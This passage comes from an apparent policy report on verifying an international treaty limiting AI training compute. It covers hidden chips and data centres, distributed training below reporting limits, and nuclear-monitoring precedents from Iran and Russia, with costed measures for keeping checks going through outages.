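If the share is 10%, China could hide up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the original median. The verifier could still locate 97.75% of the world's chips, but only 85% of those in China, down from 95%. If the share is 25%, China could hide up to 9 million, and the verifier could locate 95.5% of the world's chips and 70% of those in China.

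These are upper limits, which would be reached only if China hid every chip that the verifier could no longer trace. Under the plan, auditors would also visit the chip factories, and those visits would make up for much of the missing paperwork. The loss of paperwork matters more before an agreement, when each government has to work out from abroad how many chips the other should declare.

### Large sites and scattered ones

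The usual reply to worries about hidden projects is that serious AI work needs a lot of hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Closing a national network doesn't change the physical needs of a large site. One with 100,000 H100s still needs about 100 MW of power, a substation and a way to remove the heat.

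A state could try to put an undeclared data centre somewhere unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip site under the sea is technically feasible but very difficult to run, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Repairs are much easier in mines and excavated caverns, and the digging could pass for ordinary mining. An ordinary industrial building is easier still, since the servers arrive in normal shipments and the staff don't stand out.

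Whether a site's land and power use would reveal a banned training run depends on the limit in the agreement. Published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The smallest site that satellites reliably find has about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would take nearly eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations but only a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. Satellites are therefore a reasonable safeguard for a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> but a weak one for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>.

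A state could also split the work among sites too small to notice, using low-bandwidth methods that let distant data centres share a training run. Ten thousand chips would fill 100 containers, each holding 100 chips and drawing about 100 kilowatts, as much as a mid-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed that size, and millions of other commercial customers use a similar amount of power.

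MIRI's proposed treaty would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but an evader could stay below that limit by using thousands of small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes a limit on memory as well. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Training a frontier model would then take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. MIRI thinks such a network is highly unlikely to stay secret, because somebody would report it or an inspection of one site would lead to the others.

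That argument is stronger against a company than against a government. A state that controls its telephone company already has thousands of small buildings with steady power use, fibre connections and regular visits from technicians. The technicians would be the main risk to secrecy, and a closed network makes it harder for them to report anything abroad. But the state would also need to obtain the chips without leaving a gap in the sales records, which is difficult while a few foreign companies make most of them and gets easier as the country makes more of its own.

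An agreement could protect some of these sources. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START prohibited each side from interfering with the other's means of monitoring, such as satellites. An AI agreement could extend that rule to public records by requiring each party to keep its building permits, land records and server tenders open to foreign readers, and by treating any blocking of them as interference. A state could still falsify or omit a permit, but inspectors could compare the records with satellite images and ask about any building that appeared in only one.

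## Keeping checks going when the connection is cut

A war, a government decision or a damaged cable can cut off a verifier's data from a country within a day. The IAEA has had this problem in Iran since 2021, and several nuclear-test monitoring stations in Russia stopped transmitting for days in August 2019. In both cases the cables mattered less than gaps in the rules, which did not specify who would hold the data during the interruption or what had to happen when it stopped arriving.

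### Iran's sealed recordings

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief and let the IAEA install cameras and online instruments beyond those its ordinary inspection agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran was about to abandon the extra measures. Murphy's *IAEA Chief Grossi Describes Black Box-Type Deal Reached with Iran* reported a compromise in which the instruments would keep recording for up to three months but inspectors could read the data only afterwards. The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring* says Iran would hand over the recordings if Washington lifted its sanctions and delete them if it did not. Crisis Group reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told critics the agency would be "basically flying blind" without the compromise.

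The deal lapsed in June 2021, but the instruments stayed on for another year and the agency serviced them every three months. That June, after alleged sabotage, Iran took down the four cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Replacements went up in December. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency lost some of the Karaj data and could not be certain that Iran had made nothing there in the meantime.

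In June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove monitoring equipment. Inspectors took out 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter, and left them in Iran under seal. The IAEA thought it could still check Iran's declarations if the equipment went back within three to four weeks. After twelve weeks, it expected "considerable challenges" in checking them, even if Iran produced every record and the sealed recordings proved complete. By September 2025, it had concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate Iran had produced.

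Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there, but they lost that access too when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The agency stopped its checks that day for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Grossi told the agency's board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA 2025). The next day the board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement that had let the inspectors back in. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

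The most worrying gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but by November 2026 it had gone unchecked for 17 months. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA says it cannot give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Its analysts saw vehicles in satellite images regularly using the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but couldn't see what they carried. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

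The parties disagree about whose fault this is. Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's ambassador replied that this blames the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran argues that threats of attack make normal inspections impossible, while Grossi maintains that nothing can suspend the inspection agreement. An AI agreement should state whether such threats can suspend inspections. It should also anticipate the fear behind Iran's demands for confidentiality, since a list of declared data centres and their power connections would help an attacker choose targets.

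A gap in monitoring would be harder to make up for afterward with AI than with uranium. If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can measure the uranium they find and compare it with the 9,874.9 kg the IAEA estimated for the whole stockpile in June 2025. Chips look the same after a secret training run as before it, and the resulting model is a file that fits on a drive.

### Russian stations that stopped transmitting

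On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people. American researchers concluded that the nuclear engine of a cruise missile had probably blown up. The CTBTO, which monitors the world for nuclear tests, has 80 stations that detect radioactive particles in the air, seven of them in Russia. By 13 August only two of the seven were sending data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. The two stations nearest the blast had gone offline on 10 August, just before any particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation posted by the CTBTO's head (The Moscow Times, 2019).

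Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". The deputy foreign minister added that sending the data was voluntary, which a CTBTO spokesperson confirmed to ABC News. It was voluntary partly because the treaty that bans nuclear tests is not yet in force. Russia had therefore broken no rule, whatever caused the data to stop.

Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to stop sending data independently within days of each other. The calculation assumes that the failures were independent. Suppose each of the seven stations is independently down 5% of the time. The chance that at least five are down on a given day is then about six in a million. But if all seven also rely on one link that fails 1% of the time, the chance is at least 1%, more than a thousand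 times higher. The calculation therefore makes separate chance failures implausible, but it can't exclude a single fault that Russia's engineers could see and outsiders could not. The timing at the two nearest stations is better evidence of intent.

Two stations resumed by 20 August and began sending their backlog of data, but according to TASS they were in Peleduy and Bilibino, far to the east of the blast. Late data can still resolve doubts if the station recorded and signed it on the day, which is a good reason to make AI recorders sign data as they record it.

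Parties can disagree about whether the data flow was interrupted. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). The CTBTO disputed this (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). The parties at both ends of a verification link should therefore log every outage and exchange the logs regularly, before a dispute arises.

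### A line for arms-control messages

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff on duty around the clock exchange messages in agreed formats over dedicated links, originally satellite circuits, that don't use the public internet. Under the New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, for example when a missile moved or a bomber left its base.

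Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and soon stopped sending the treaty's notifications, though it continued to announce ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. Because the line still worked, nobody could mistake the missing messages for a technical fault. A dedicated link can't make a government send anything, but its main advantage for a verifier is that it removes the excuse of a technical fault, which Russia gave in 2019.

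### What to write into an agreement

An AI agreement could combine five measures. The table gives their rough costs for one site with 20,000 chips, assuming that an inspector costs €200,000 a year and a courier trip €5,000. The storage cost uses the drive prices in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate.

| Measure | Rough cost | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate link named in the treaty | A few thousand euros a year for a satellite terminal | The host can jam it or stop using it |
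| Sealed storage at the site | €600,000 for drives that hold a month of traffic from one full 100 Gbit/s link | The host controls the building and can withhold or destroy the records |
| Monthly couriers | €60,000 a year | They need visas and open airports, and their news can be a month old |
| Resident inspectors | €1 million a year for five people, enough to staff one post day and night | The host can expel them, and a war can force them out |
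| Inspection after a set period of silence | €130,000 for ten people for two weeks | The host can refuse, which proves a refusal and nothing more |

Together these come to less than €2 million a year. At about $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $600 million. The IAEA estimated that its extra work under the Iranian nuclear deal cost €10.4 million a year.

The treaty should say what may travel over the separate link, because the host will want to be sure that it carries no secrets. Even a very poor link can carry the daily summary of a site's hashes, and a government that cuts its population off from the internet can keep one open, as Iran kept connections open for its approved users.

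Iran could bargain with its recordings because every copy was in Iran and their release depended on sanctions. Camera footage of a nuclear workshop is sensitive, but hashes reveal almost nothing about the underlying data, so under an AI agreement the verifier can keep its own copy of the hashes abroad and leave only the data with the operator. A second copy at the verifier's embassy would guard against a fire or an attack like the one at Karaj. The treaty should also forbid either side from making access to the records depend on any other dispute.

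Couriers can carry hashes out in a diplomatic bag, which international law forbids the host country to open. The IAEA's equipment in Iran needed attention only every three months, so a recorder can probably run unattended between visits. But a verifier that hears from a site only every three months could miss a complete training run, so couriers should visit at least monthly, and more often at large sites.

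Resident inspectors have been used before. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted until 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

If a loss of contact triggers an inspection, the inspectors will need documents that they can no longer request over the network. Avellar and Grunewald propose that a company submit its inventory of serial numbers and a map of its racks before a visit. Each party should deposit these documents when the agreement starts, send updates by courier, and issue the inspectors' visas in advance.

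### Thirty days of silence

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a party with a declared cluster of 20,000 H100s goes dark for 30 days. If the chips run at 40% of their peak, they can perform

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

or twice the limit. They would reach 10<sup>25</sup> after about 14 days. If the cluster had already done 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of a declared run when the link failed, it could pass the limit in less than six days simply by carrying on. The verifier therefore needs to know how far each run had got at the last contact.

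How much of this doubt remains after the 30 days depends on the evidence.

| Evidence | Work that could remain hidden |
|---|---|
| The party's word | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Inspectors who arrive on day 12 and stay | 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Complete sealed records, in which declared jobs account for 85% of what the chips could do | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Complete sealed records that account for all the chips' time, except for a 36-hour power cut at the recorder | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
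| Complete sealed records that account for all the chips' time | About 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The last row assumes the same sample of 3,200 random challenges as before, which would probably expose an operator that had misreported 0.1% of the work. The third row leaves more doubt because the records don't show that the other 15% of capacity was idle. A sealed electricity meter would help show whether it was.

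Inspectors who arrive without sealed records can count the chips, watch them from then on and search for unexplained weights, but they can't reconstruct the first 12 days. The visit is still very useful, because the 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations the chips could have done in that time are too few to start and finish a forbidden run. Inspectors should count the chips first, because 20,000 H100s in servers of eight weigh about 300 tonnes, and a few dozen lorries could have moved them all to another building.

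The 12 days consist of a seven-day deadline and five days for the inspectors to travel and get in. An agreement can set the deadline for each site with the same arithmetic:

deadline + travel time < limit ÷ operations the site can perform in a day.

A site with 100,000 H100s reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations in under three days, and one with a million reaches it in about seven hours, so no deadline can enforce a limit that low at sites of this size. These sites need resident inspectors and sealed records from the beginning. If the limit is 10<sup>27</sup>, a million chips take 29 days to reach it, and the seven-day deadline works again.

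The agreement also has to limit the total time a party spends disconnected. Otherwise, a party could repeatedly disconnect for six days and reconnect for one without ever missing the seven-day deadline. With 20,000 chips, a limit of ten days offline in any 90 would keep the unexplained work in that period below 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A party that expects a longer closure could switch off some of its chips under seal so that the amount of unexplained work stops growing. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, switching off all 20,000 would cost nearly $1 million a day.

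### A general shutdown or a targeted one

If an AI agreement treated any disconnection as a breach, Iran's three recent shutdowns would have led to three accusations without any evidence about its data centres.

Measurements from outside a country can show whether the whole country has lost its connection or only the verifier has. If banks and ministries are still exchanging traffic with the rest of the world while the verifier's line is down, the likeliest explanations are a local fault, which the host can quickly demonstrate, or a decision to cut the line. A national shutdown is harder to interpret because a government could order one as cover for cutting off the verifier, or take advantage of one it had ordered for another reason.

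The timing of an outage can help show whether it was deliberate, as it did with the Russian stations. If the verifier issues its challenges at random times, an honest party's outages should be no more common after a challenge than before one. A single outage after a challenge is weak evidence, but a site that has lost its connection within a day of four challenges out of five deserves a visit. The party's behaviour on other channels is even more informative. A government that telephones the verifier on the first day, reads out the site's latest hash and offers to admit a courier gives up most of what it could gain from the outage.

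The agreement's deadline can trigger an inspection whatever caused the lost connection, and only a party that refuses the inspection would be in breach. The verifier then doesn't have to prove intent from abroad, and honest governments should find this easier to accept.

War is the exception, because inspectors may be unable to travel and the other party may be the attacker. The agreement could suspend its deadlines for as long as inspectors can't safely enter, then require the inspected party to account for the whole period from its sealed records before it starts another large training run. It could also forbid attacks on declared data centres, which would give governments a reason to declare them. The IAEA's member states have adopted resolutions condemning attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, but these did not protect Iran's sites in 2025 or 2026.
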